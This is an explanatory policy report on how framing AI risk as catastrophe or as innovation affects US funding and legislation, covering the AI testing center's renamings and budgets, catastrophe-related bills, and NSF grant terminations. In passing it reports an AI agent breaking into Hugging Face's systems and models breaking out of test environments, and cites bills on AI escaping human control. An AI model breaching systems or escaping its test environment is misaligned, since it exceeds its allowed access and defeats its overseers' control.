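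The first-round script cited warnings of catastrophe from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants hadn't heard about. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect, and conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation.

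Engagious didn't report how many people took part, and it changed other things between the rounds. For example, the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a line about AI making people dumber. The results therefore can't be attributed to the breach alone. Still, the explanation is plausible, because conservatives who distrust technology executives have no reason to believe their predictions but can believe a report of something that happened.

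### Why is willingness to protest a poor guide to a budget line?

Getting a line into an explanatory statement takes only a few willing appropriators, not the thousands of deeply committed people a street protest needs. A message that doesn't move most voters could therefore be enough, provided it doesn't provoke opposition. None of these experiments measured opposition to a budget request.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly. They take this as a reason to get the public involved, but someone who wants a small testing program could reasonably decide to spend the time with committee staff instead. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the same disagreement among campaigners. In it, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that the AI safety community's best assets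 are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies will shape what it does. McCoy's argument is stronger for regulation, which companies will fight, than for a line in an explanatory statement.

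A message can also raise support for rules while lowering support for spending. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative environmental messages increased support for regulation but reduced support for government subsidies of AI-enabled technology. Those subsidies pay for adopting AI rather than testing it, and voters who dislike AI might be glad to fund the testers. Even so, a message that persuades people to sign a petition won't necessarily make them want their taxes spent.

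One recent poll comes closer to CAISI's work. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI regulation. The group asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which fairly describes part of CAISI's work. That is still a comfortable majority, but it is much easier for voters to approve of testing than to choose it over other uses of the money.

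Appropriators making that choice also know things survey respondents don't, such as which colleague will object. One who privately fears losing control of AI may still leave the phrase out of a committee report, while another might include it after a single good briefing. Polls of the public can't show which of these will happen.

### Which legislators have used the language of catastrophe?

With a staff of three, the British campaign group ControlAI took its warnings directly to politicians and persuaded more than 100 members across both houses of Parliament, from several parties, to support AI safety measures publicly. The statement they backed refers to the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that politicians can be persuaded to take up the subject, especially since extinction ranked last in the experiments with the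 public.

ControlAI's campaign is much weaker evidence about budgets. A politician risks little by signing a statement, and the signatories are a small fraction of the well over a thousand members of the two chambers. ControlAI also had no comparison group that heard a milder message, so we can't tell whether talk of "trustworthy AI" would have gained fewer signatures or more. And under Parliament's rules only the government can propose public spending, so ordinary members could not have added a budget line for AI testing themselves, however many signed.

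In Washington, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began work on November 19, 2026. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest, and it cannot pass bills or spend money. Smalley counted seven Republicans among the 26 founders and called that notable because the White House opposed regulating AI. The co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The launch statement warned of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security".

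The founders combined catastrophe framing with an appeal to a broad coalition. They put "innovation" in the group's name, and Whitesides promised "targeted" solutions that would not endanger innovation. The warning about loss of control appears in the explanation of why the group exists. An advocate could write a budget request the same way, giving it a dull title and stating the risk frankly in the second paragraph.

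Seven Republicans is only about 3 percent of the party's House members, and those who joined the caucus were presumably already worried. The press release also credited events more than arguments, saying that the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's later warning that its own models had broken out of test environments, showed why Congress needed to understand these risks. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, gives a similar account of what had Congress's attention. Advocates had been using the same words for years, but in late 2026 they had an example, which is also what moved Engagious's conservatives.

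### What happened to bills about catastrophe?

Members of Congress have introduced several bills justified by AI catastrophe, with very different demands.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Danger | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D) | AI-assisted biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks | Federal review of safeguards before release |
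| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control and use by adversaries | Compulsory testing through the Department of Energy |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, 2026 | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Superintelligent AI | Monitoring of AI's ability to do AI research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Superintelligent AI | A ban, and a pause in advanced AI development |

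None of these bills has become law, but that is weak evidence that Congress rejects warnings of catastrophe, because Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce on any subject. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the first of these bills only weeks before that Congress ended and he retired. It lapsed then, as all unfinished bills do, whatever their subject. Its title is also about American dominance, so it isn't a clear example of catastrophe framing.

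Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were blunter. Their bill would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The program would look for signs that a system could escape human control and give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Hawley is a conservative Republican and Blumenthal a liberal Democrat, so open talk of losing control did not prevent a bipartisan bill. Companies facing those fines would have good reason to fight the bill however its sponsors justified it.

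Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar demanded far more in a bill that, Reason magazine reported in November 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. By then Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. He had changed what he proposed to do first about catastrophe, though he was no less worried about it.

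The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the most useful comparison with that ban. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the sponsors openly presented their bill as a response to superintelligence, the same danger that Sanders and Casar named. But they wanted only to monitor how well the most advanced AI systems can do AI research on their own, and Whitesides found a Republican partner, Pat Harrigan. One pair of bills with different sponsors can't settle much, but it fits the idea that what a bill demands determines who will sign on at least as much as the danger it describes.

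The AI Policy Institute's poll had similar results. Its pollsters described mandatory standards as a way to prevent extreme risks, including AI that creates biological weapons or evades human control. Voters preferred those standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. Even after reading about catastrophe, they also preferred standards to a stricter remedy, a ban on more powerful systems, by 66 percent to 21. When the pollsters offered only a temporary ban or no rules, the ban won by 63 percent to 17. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the main safety questions.

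When a proposal asks for little, warning of catastrophe may hardly affect public support. Engagious's participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One policy would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, which is close to the core of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation." If the same is true of spending, naming a specific test and its cost may matter more than whether a funding request opens with "safety" or "innovation."

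The same legislators also support bills that are framed in other ways. Whitesides, Harrigan and Moran all backed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, whose sponsors and cosponsors included six House Republicans, among them Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill to put CAISI into law. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides lists endorsers including Google, a software trade association and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. None of the catastrophe bills is known to have attracted such a wide coalition, though a bill about collaboration presumably also burdens companies less than compulsory testing or a ban.

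The bills by Romney, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Sanders and Casar would all have restricted particular companies, which a larger testing budget would not do. Their fate is therefore a poor guide to how appropriators would treat a funding request that mentioned catastrophe. Negotiations between the House and Senate committees would be a better test if their reports proposed the same sum for CAISI but one cited loss of control as the reason and the other cited innovation.

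## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute's budget as its name changed?

The federal government's AI testing center has had three official names under two presidents, and a pending House bill proposes a fourth. Its budget has changed much less. The center had about $10 million in fiscal 2026, and Congress has not yet decided whether to provide the $27 million the administration wants for fiscal 2027.

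This is a rare case of a program changing its label while staying in the same agency. But it doesn't show how funding under a catastrophe label compares with funding under a broad one, because the center never had a name like "Office for Preventing AI Catastrophe". Even "safety" is a broad label that covers faulty medical software as well as engineered pandemics.

### From safety to super intelligence

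The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), leading AI companies volunteered to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" and to share details of their models with the new office.

In June 2025, five months into President Trump's second term, the office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the center's purposes as speeding up AI innovation, spreading American AI around the world, securing an advantage over foreign competitors, testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studying the most advanced Chinese models. Testing for dangerous abilities was already part of the office's work under President Biden, but the commercial goals are probably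 new.

The third name, adopted in autumn 2026, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The "AI" in CAISSI now stands for "Advancing Innovation". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for any artificial intelligence, and the White House now writes of US leadership "on SI". In their bills, Bernie Sanders and George Whitesides used nearly the same word for machines so capable that people might lose control of them. The new name includes the campaigners' most alarming word but doesn't commit the center to working on that danger.

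### Did the center's budget stay near $10 million?

NIST's main budget tables include the center in the agency's AI work rather than listing it separately. The first two rows below show enacted funding.

| | NIST laboratory programs | All NIST AI work | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $857.2 million | $51 million | Not shown separately |
| Fiscal 2026 | $843.9 million | $56 million | $11 million |
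| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $729.2 million | $73 million | $27 million |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | $725.4 million | No amount in the bill's NIST paragraphs | No amount in the bill's NIST paragraphs |

The Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The fiscal 2026 documents support that figure, but there is less evidence for fiscal 2025, when NIST was on a full-year continuing resolution. NIST's total for AI rose by only $5 million between the two years, so the center can't have gained more than that when it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute, unless NIST took money from its other AI projects.

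NIST's figures for the center and for all its AI work are each $1 million above the amounts in the explanatory statement, so NIST may be counting the same extra million in both.

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers when Congress settled the funding for both years. The center began under a Democratic president, and it still exists and gets money after one change of party.

NIST also spent its AI money slowly. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, or 75 percent, compared with 97 percent of its money for quantum science and 98 percent for biotechnology. Vacant jobs don't explain the difference, because the ratio of working staff to authorized posts was about 83 percent in all three fields. The leftover $12.8 million was more than the center's budget for the following year.

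NIST kept the money it left unspent in fiscal 2025. It planned to commit $70 million to AI in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. A new president took office and the center changed its name in fiscal 2025, so disruption is an obvious possible explanation for the unspent money. But NIST doesn't break that money down by project, and one delayed contract could account for much of it. Whatever the cause, a shortage of appropriations wasn't the only thing limiting NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025.

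### What would the center do with $27 million?

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would add $16 million to the center's existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, confirms that total. NIST's slides from June 2026 gave it as $28 million, apparently because they included almost $1 million for inflation across all of NIST's AI work. The administration also wanted to cut NIST's overall budget, mostly by dropping earmarks and closing a program for small manufacturers.

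About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out how well they perform, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would go to research and to published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values".

An advocate worried about catastrophe would probably count some of the $11 million as relevant and none of the $5 million. At most, just over two-thirds of the increase would be relevant, and the share would be lower if the center spent much of its testing budget on measuring ordinary performance. Even half of the $11 million would be a large addition for a center of this size.

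The planned jobs give a better idea of the center's work than its mission statement does. NIST wants 34 new posts, including five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. It lists only one "AI standards architect", although "standards" was in the center's name when NIST wrote the request. Pay and benefits would take up about a third of the new money in the first year, because NIST assumes a quarter of the posts will be empty. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment.

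NIST proposed to judge the increase by the number of reports on advanced AI models that the center publishes. With the extra money, it expected to publish eight in fiscal 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen counts the same as one on how well a Chinese model writes software, so the center could meet its target every year even if the share of its reports about safety fell to almost nothing. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research.

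### Where do the fiscal 2027 bills stand?

The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026), the vote followed party lines, and Democrats complained that the bill would weaken the country's economic competitiveness. Republicans on the committee had justified AI spending as a way to compete with China, so both parties appealed to competition.

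The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), as the committee reported it, would give NIST's research account $1 billion. About $275 million of that is for earmarks, which leaves $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president requested. The bill's paragraphs on NIST mention neither AI nor the center. Any amount for the center would be in the committee's accompanying report.

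The committee was much more explicit about the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The president wanted to end its federal funding, but the committee wrote $175 million for it into the bill, about 16 times what the AI center gets. The program's name isn't exciting, but its support doesn't depend much on the name, because members of Congress can visit a center and meet the local companies it has helped.

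Appropriators had also rejected a large cut to NIST the year before. The administration asked to cut the agency's budget by $325 million in fiscal 2026, but a House subcommittee proposed raising it by nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. Appropriators' support for NIST therefore extends beyond their interest in AI, and the center may benefit from it whatever its name.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Commerce, Justice and Science bill on November 12. It totals $81.1 billion, roughly $4 billion more than the House committee's bill. Negotiators would have to settle that difference before they could set the smaller amounts within the total, and a figure for the center in either committee's text would only be a starting point for negotiation.

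A final bill funding NIST doesn't look close. In early December Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, proposed extending the current stopgap from December 11, 2026, to March 19, 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which contains his proposal, would also provide full-year funding for Congress's operations, military construction and veterans' programs, but not for NIST. The amendment's explanatory statement would apply only to the full-year funding, so it would contain no new instructions for NIST about AI.

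A stopgap normally keeps an agency at about the previous year's rate of spending. If Congress accepts Cole's proposal, the center will go without the increase for almost half of fiscal 2027, and the Congress elected in November 2026 will write the final bill. In the meantime, NIST could move some money to the center, but only from laboratories that already expect cuts.

### What did H.R. 9363 add to the center?

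H.R. 9363, Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. The draft sent to the committee still called it the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in the table of contents, so the drafters missed one place when they replaced "standards" with "security".

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) never uses the word "safety", but it would give the center a lot of safety work. The director would arrange voluntary agreements with AI companies to test their most advanced systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would also evaluate foreign systems, compare American AI with that of rival countries, and help NIST's laboratories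 develop standards for security and reliability.

The draft includes protections meant to reassure companies. The center would have no power to regulate, and governments could not regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. The center would need the company's consent to publish that information. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presented the resulting legislation as a way to evaluate security risks, strengthen voluntary cooperation with industry and support American leadership.

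The draft authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. That is nearly twice what the center had in fiscal 2026, but $7 million less than the president wants for 2027. A law meant to strengthen the center could therefore set a ceiling below the administration's request. Appropriators can exceed such ceilings, though doing so gives opponents an extra argument. The center's legal mandate would expire five years after the bill became law. If the president had signed it in summer 2026, the mandate would have lapsed before the start of fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

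Members offered seven amendments to Obernolte's revised text, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting.

| Proposed addition | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for AI agents | Foster (D) | Passed |
| Research on explaining how AI models work | Foushee (D) | Passed |
| Assessing trends in autonomous AI research | Whitesides (D) | Passed |
| Child-safety assessments | Foushee (D) | Withdrawn |
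| Raising the authorization to $100 million | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |
| Hiring as many technical experts as the work requires | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |
| Authorizing appropriations and reimbursement of loans | Lofgren (D) | Withdrawn |

Every addition that passed gave the center more to do, but no amendment about money or staff passed. The bill came out of committee with the same $20 million a year and the same limit of 15 on the experts the center could hire outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay.

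Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. He withdrew his $100 million amendment because, he told the committee, nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Roll Call also quoted the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, who supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid one that would "undermine future progress on the bill". The members agreed that AI needed testing but postponed the harder question of how much to spend on it, which partly explains the unanimous vote.

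With $100 million, the center would have had a somewhat larger budget than its British counterpart, which has about $80 million if the Associated Press's comparison is right. Opposition from AI companies doesn't seem to have been the whole problem, because by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money.

Whitesides's amendment is the most interesting one for people who worry about catastrophe. It tells the center to track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own, which is also the aim of his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which is openly concerned with catastrophe. The committee approved much the same idea by voice vote under the heading of security and innovation. This looks like a success for broad labels, but it also helped that the amendment added a task to a popular bill and provided no money.

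Foushee's interpretability amendment changed less than it seems to, because the draft already listed interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) among the subjects on which NIST's laboratories should develop standards. The amendment added research on the subject.

Her proposed child-safety assessments did worse and were withdrawn, even though messages about children had done well in the American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. The committee's record doesn't include a reason for the withdrawal. Members can't have considered the subject too divisive in general, because at the same meeting they voted to amend a different bill to include workshops on how classroom AI affects children. Perhaps they thought the work belonged elsewhere or wanted to keep the center focused on security, in which case the broad label wasn't enough to get every topic included.

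The bill could also become part of a larger package. Obernolte was working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would combine the center's legal mandate with rules for advanced models and limits on many state AI laws. Members might then support or oppose the center because of their views on state laws, and its name would hardly matter.

### Did the new names save the center?

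The best argument that the institute needed a broader label to win money starts with how easily the administration could have closed it. No law specifically authorized the institute, and it was created under President Biden. Dropping "safety" from the name let officials keep a useful office without seeming to continue Biden's policy. Less than a year later, they asked Congress to give it about two and a half times as much money, while proposing to cut every other part of NIST's laboratory budget except measurement services.

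But the administration may have wanted somebody to test AI models. The center had also lasted five months under Trump with its old name, and Congress passed the full-year resolution for fiscal 2025 during that time. The old name therefore didn't lead to an immediate shutdown, but the administration might still have closed the AI Safety Institute later, since a new administration takes a while to reorganize anything.

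NIST's budget allows a better comparison because the agency groups AI with quantum science and biotechnology and justifies all three as sources of innovation, competitiveness and national security. If that justification were enough to protect a program's funding, the three should have fared about equally well.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | President's request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
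| Quantum science | $62.0 million | $90.0 million | $62.0 million |
| Biotechnology | $41.1 million | $57.4 million | $38.0 million |

Funding for the three fields did not move together. In fiscal 2026 it rose by 45 percent for quantum science and 40 percent for biotechnology, but by only 10 percent for AI. The president then proposed to reverse the quantum and biotechnology increases and raise AI funding by 30 percent. A justification shared by all three fields can't explain why Congress favored quantum science and biotechnology while the president favored AI. NIST created these categories for its 2027 request, so it must have sorted the earlier spending into them afterward. That sorting may account for some of the differences, but they are too large for it to be the likely explanation.

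The comparison suggests that White House officials specifically wanted more AI testing, and that words like "innovation" were at most a condition for funding it. Keeping the word "safety" could still have disqualified the program. Quantum science never had to change its name, so its budget isn't evidence of what happens to a program that refuses to.

The center's steady budget doesn't show whether the names mattered. It would have stayed at about $10 million if a new name had saved the center from closing, and also if nobody had cared about the name. It would look different only if the name had attracted a lot of new money. The names may have made no difference, since the sum was so small that few members of Congress can have noticed it, and the autumn 2026 name came too late to influence either the president's request or the House committee's bill.

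The record best fits a more modest claim, that the new names kept the center alive but haven't yet made it grow. The lack of growth has good support. A friendly committee praised the center and added to its work but put off the question of money, and the president's proposed increase is waiting on a spending bill that Congress may not finish before spring. However, a stopgap spending bill would hold back a program with any name, and the center's two changes of director in 2026 can't have helped it make a case for more money. The claim that the new names kept the center alive rests mainly on the fact that it was renamed and not closed.

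Commerce Department records from early 2025 would be the most useful evidence on whether the new name saved the center. If officials had planned to close or shrink it and dropped those plans once it was renamed, that would be strong evidence that the name saved it. If they had already decided to keep its staff and projects, the change would look more cosmetic. It would also help to compare the center with other small offices from the Biden years, especially those that did similar technical work but kept their names. If most of those lost their funding, the case that renaming helped would be much stronger than it is with only one surviving center as evidence.

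The final budget for fiscal 2027 will show whether the center can grow under its new names, but it won't isolate their effect. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, between the House committee's bill and the Senate committee's, so a larger amount in the Senate's text could reflect that incident, the new name or the Senate's larger total. A final sum close to $27 million would be more informative if negotiators also cut quantum science and biotechnology as the president had asked, because Congress would then have singled out AI testing, which it did not do in fiscal 2026.

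None of this would show whether the center still does what its founders wanted. That would require comparing its relevant share before and after June 2025. H.R. 9363 as drafted would provide some of the needed information by requiring the Commerce Department to report the center's budget, goals and measures of success to two congressional committees every year.

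## When does a broad label lose support?

A broad label loses support when one of the aims under it becomes unacceptable to the people who control the money. Each added aim attracts supporters but also opponents, who have little influence until an election puts them in charge. In 2025, the new Trump administration objected to the work on fairness and misinformation done under the labels "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI. Officials dropped that work and the word "safety", though they kept backing some of the technical research.

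The risk of political attack grows with the number of aims a program has. Suppose each aim has a 10 percent chance of becoming a target when control of government changes. A program with five independent aims has a 41 percent chance that at least one becomes a target. Aims usually aren't independent, though. Fairness, misinformation and climate work get most of their support from the same party, so they tend to come under attack together. This lowers the chance of an attack below 41 percent, but an attack would hit more of the program.

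The damage also depends on how carefully opponents choose what to cut. They can remove only the aim they dislike, or drop everything that carries the label because that is quicker. The federal government did both in 2025.

### What came under "trustworthy" AI?

In 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It lists fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system, along with reliability, safety, security and explainability. The same year, the Biden administration told NIST to set up a consortium of outside partners to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National (2026). About 200 companies, universities and other organizations had joined by the consortium's launch in 2024, and NIST expected them to work on everything from AI safety to tools for labeling AI-generated images.

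Combining these subjects made technical sense. A model that fails on unfamiliar data may fail most often for groups of people who rarely appear in its training data, so researchers studying robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) and researchers studying fairness can use many of the same tests. But the combination also tied a field that had drawn little political controversy to two of the most disputed subjects in Washington.

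CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, soon attracted attention for the organizations it worked with. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organization, asked NIST for all messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained any of a list of terms, starting with "misinformation". Answering a records request takes little more than staff time, but this one shows how an office that tested AI models could come under suspicion in a dispute about online speech.

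### How did the Cruz list come about?

In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working under Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, published a report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. They flagged 3,483 grants, worth $2.05 billion, as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Republicans were then in the Senate minority and could do little about the grants. By February 2025 they controlled the Senate and the White House, and Cruz released the full database of grants with the committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*.

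The staff began with 32,198 grants and searched their descriptions for about 700 words and phrases. Removing grants with no hits or only one left 25,981, or four-fifths of the total. The staff then checked the context of the hits and again removed grants with only one, which reduced the list to 6,580. Removing grants that used ambiguous words in a scientific sense, such as research on black holes, left 3,514. The staff read 1,461 of these individually and removed another 31. The final list therefore includes more than 2,000 grants that the staff never read individually.

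The keywords include "biased", "biases" and "equity", but not "trustworthy", "misinformation" or any term for AI. A proposal to make image-recognition software more robust could get one hit for mentioning "biased" training data and another for promising to recruit students from underrepresented groups. It would then pass the single-hit rule, and only the later filters could keep it out of the database. WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz’s list of ‘woke’ science* reports that the database included research on making self-driving vehicles safer.

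Such hits arose partly because the law has, since 2010, required every NSF proposal to describe the project's benefits to society. Applicants can meet this requirement by, for example, helping more women and members of underrepresented groups enter science. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) found that the staff had flagged most of the listed grants because of these descriptions, which researchers had added in a sentence or two to comply with the law.

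Cruz's staff also calculated that DEI grants rose from 0.29 percent of those starting in 2021 to 27 percent of those starting in 2024. They took this as evidence that the Biden administration was redirecting science. Research can hardly have changed that much in three years, so much of the rise probably came from how applicants described their work, at a time when the White House wanted agencies to consider DEI in all their science. If so, many applicants were using a kind of big-tent framing, and it helped their chances until 2025.

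### How many AI grants did NSF terminate?

NSF terminated about 430 grants worth $328 million in its first wave of cuts in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, arrived at the same time. By May 21, NSF's own list had grown to 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, as COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* reported.

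Education Week (2025) reported in May that slightly more than half of the terminated grants were on the Cruz list. Only about 11 percent of the grants that Cruz's staff examined were on it, so if the two sets of grants are comparable, a listed grant was roughly eight times as likely to lose its funding as an unlisted one. NSF officials may have worked from the list or may have looked for the same things. Most listed grants kept their funding, however. If the share of terminated grants that were on the list stayed the same as terminations mounted, about 900 of the 3,483 listed grants had lost their funding by late May.

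No published count separates the AI grants from the rest. The closest substitute is the *NSF Summary* from Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminated grants. It breaks the grants down by directorate, NSF's name for its main divisions. It covers 1,043 terminated grants, so it predates the longer list.

| Directorate | Grants terminated | Value |
|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 417 | $322.7 million |
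| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 266 | $77.6 million |
| Engineering | 94 | $33.5 million |
| Computer and information science | 85 | $44.6 million |
| All others | 181 | $137.9 million |

Computing accounted for 85 of the grants (8 percent) and 7 percent of the money. That count is a poor estimate of the number of AI grants, because many computing grants have nothing to do with AI and some AI grants come from other directorates, including education.

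The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* describes one computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information and others who were helping people detect deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. Miller and Zimmer, in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, reported that Fiesler had thought this grant "totally safe" and suspected it was cut because its abstract contained the word "misinformation".

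Whether NSF ended any AI safety work depends on the definition of AI safety. Nextgov/FCW listed terminated projects to protect cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machinery such as power grids), which overlap with research on AI robustness. Nobody has confirmed or ruled out that NSF terminated a grant for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or for interpretability. Someone could settle the question in a few days by reading the abstracts of the terminated computing grants.

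The termination process made mistakes hard to correct. NSF ended grants that it said no longer served its priorities, and it told researchers that it would not consider appeals (NSF, 2025). A researcher whose abstract contained a suspicious word but whose project had nothing to do with DEI had no way to point this out to the agency. NSF also began returning new proposals that didn't fit its priorities, so a count of terminations doesn't include the projects that never started.

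Courts restored some of the money. A federal judge in California ordered reinstatements in June 2025, but in September another judge declined to block more than 1,600 terminations worth over $1 billion, The Guardian (2025) reported. In *NSF grant data update*, Scott (2026) counted $762 million left unspent in grants that were still terminated as of June 2026.

AI itself remained in favor throughout. NSF listed it first among the administration's science priorities. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences" but keeping AI research at its current level, according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. A researcher could therefore lose an AI grant because of another subject in its abstract.

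### Did safety research go down with the label?

Early in 2025, NIST sent members of CAISI's consortium a new agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. It had also removed work on authenticating content and labeling synthetic images.

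Here officials treated safety, responsibility and fairness as one package. The same edit removed both "safety" and "fairness", so advocates who cared only about catastrophe lost their word too. The word "bias" stayed, but with nearly the opposite political meaning. Under Biden it had mostly referred to unfair treatment of women and minorities. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) reported that by April 2025, Republicans in Congress were investigating efforts to curb "harmful and biased outputs" and had subpoenaed companies including Amazon, Google and Meta about them. People with different aims can support a vague word, but a new government can also redefine it.

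The White House was much more selective in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told the Commerce Department to revise NIST's risk framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). But the plan also called for research on interpretability, robustness and control of AI systems. FedScoop reported that a senior official named DEI as the "main" target of the accompanying rules on which AI systems federal agencies may buy.

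The administration dropped fairness and misinformation from the work grouped under "trustworthy AI" but kept much of the technical agenda, at least on paper. This outcome was fairly mild for people worried about catastrophe and much worse for their allies working on the dropped topics.

Something similar had happened to political science in 2013, when Congress restricted NSF's program in the field and required the agency to certify that each project served national security or US economic interests. NSF canceled the rest of that year's competition, then in 2019 replaced the program with two others, one of them named "Security and Preparedness". NSF still supported the field, but political science had spent six years under suspicion, and the new programs' names fit what Congress had asked for.

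Association with DEI may not be the main reason AI safety fell out of favor. In *The Devil You Know* (2025), Leicht tried to explain why the White House adviser David Sacks and others on the "tech right" attacked AI safety advocates so often. Populists who worried about jobs and children were more hostile to technology, but they had powerful allies in the Republican Party. Safety advocates had none, so the tech right could attack them without political consequences.

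On this account, the advocates' problem was that they had too few Republican allies, and a broader coalition could have helped if it had included more Republicans. This explains the attacks on safety advocates better than the association theory does, but it doesn't explain as well why NIST removed safety and fairness together. It may also overstate the advocates' isolation, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill about losing control of AI.

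About a year after CAISI's own renaming, NIST also dropped "safety" from its consortium's name and said that the group would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, though FedScoop noted that it was unclear what the group had been doing in the meantime. Businesses evidently didn't mind belonging to a group with "safety" in its name after the word had fallen out of favor, perhaps because membership required so little of them.

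### What happens when members mean different things by one word?

AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). It describes a coalition that depends on an ambiguous word, with members conflating several concepts under one name. Critch had asked people what they meant by "consciousness" and found that they were describing different inner experiences. Each person valued the experience they had in mind, so they all agreed that consciousness matters morally, and few realized how little else they agreed on.

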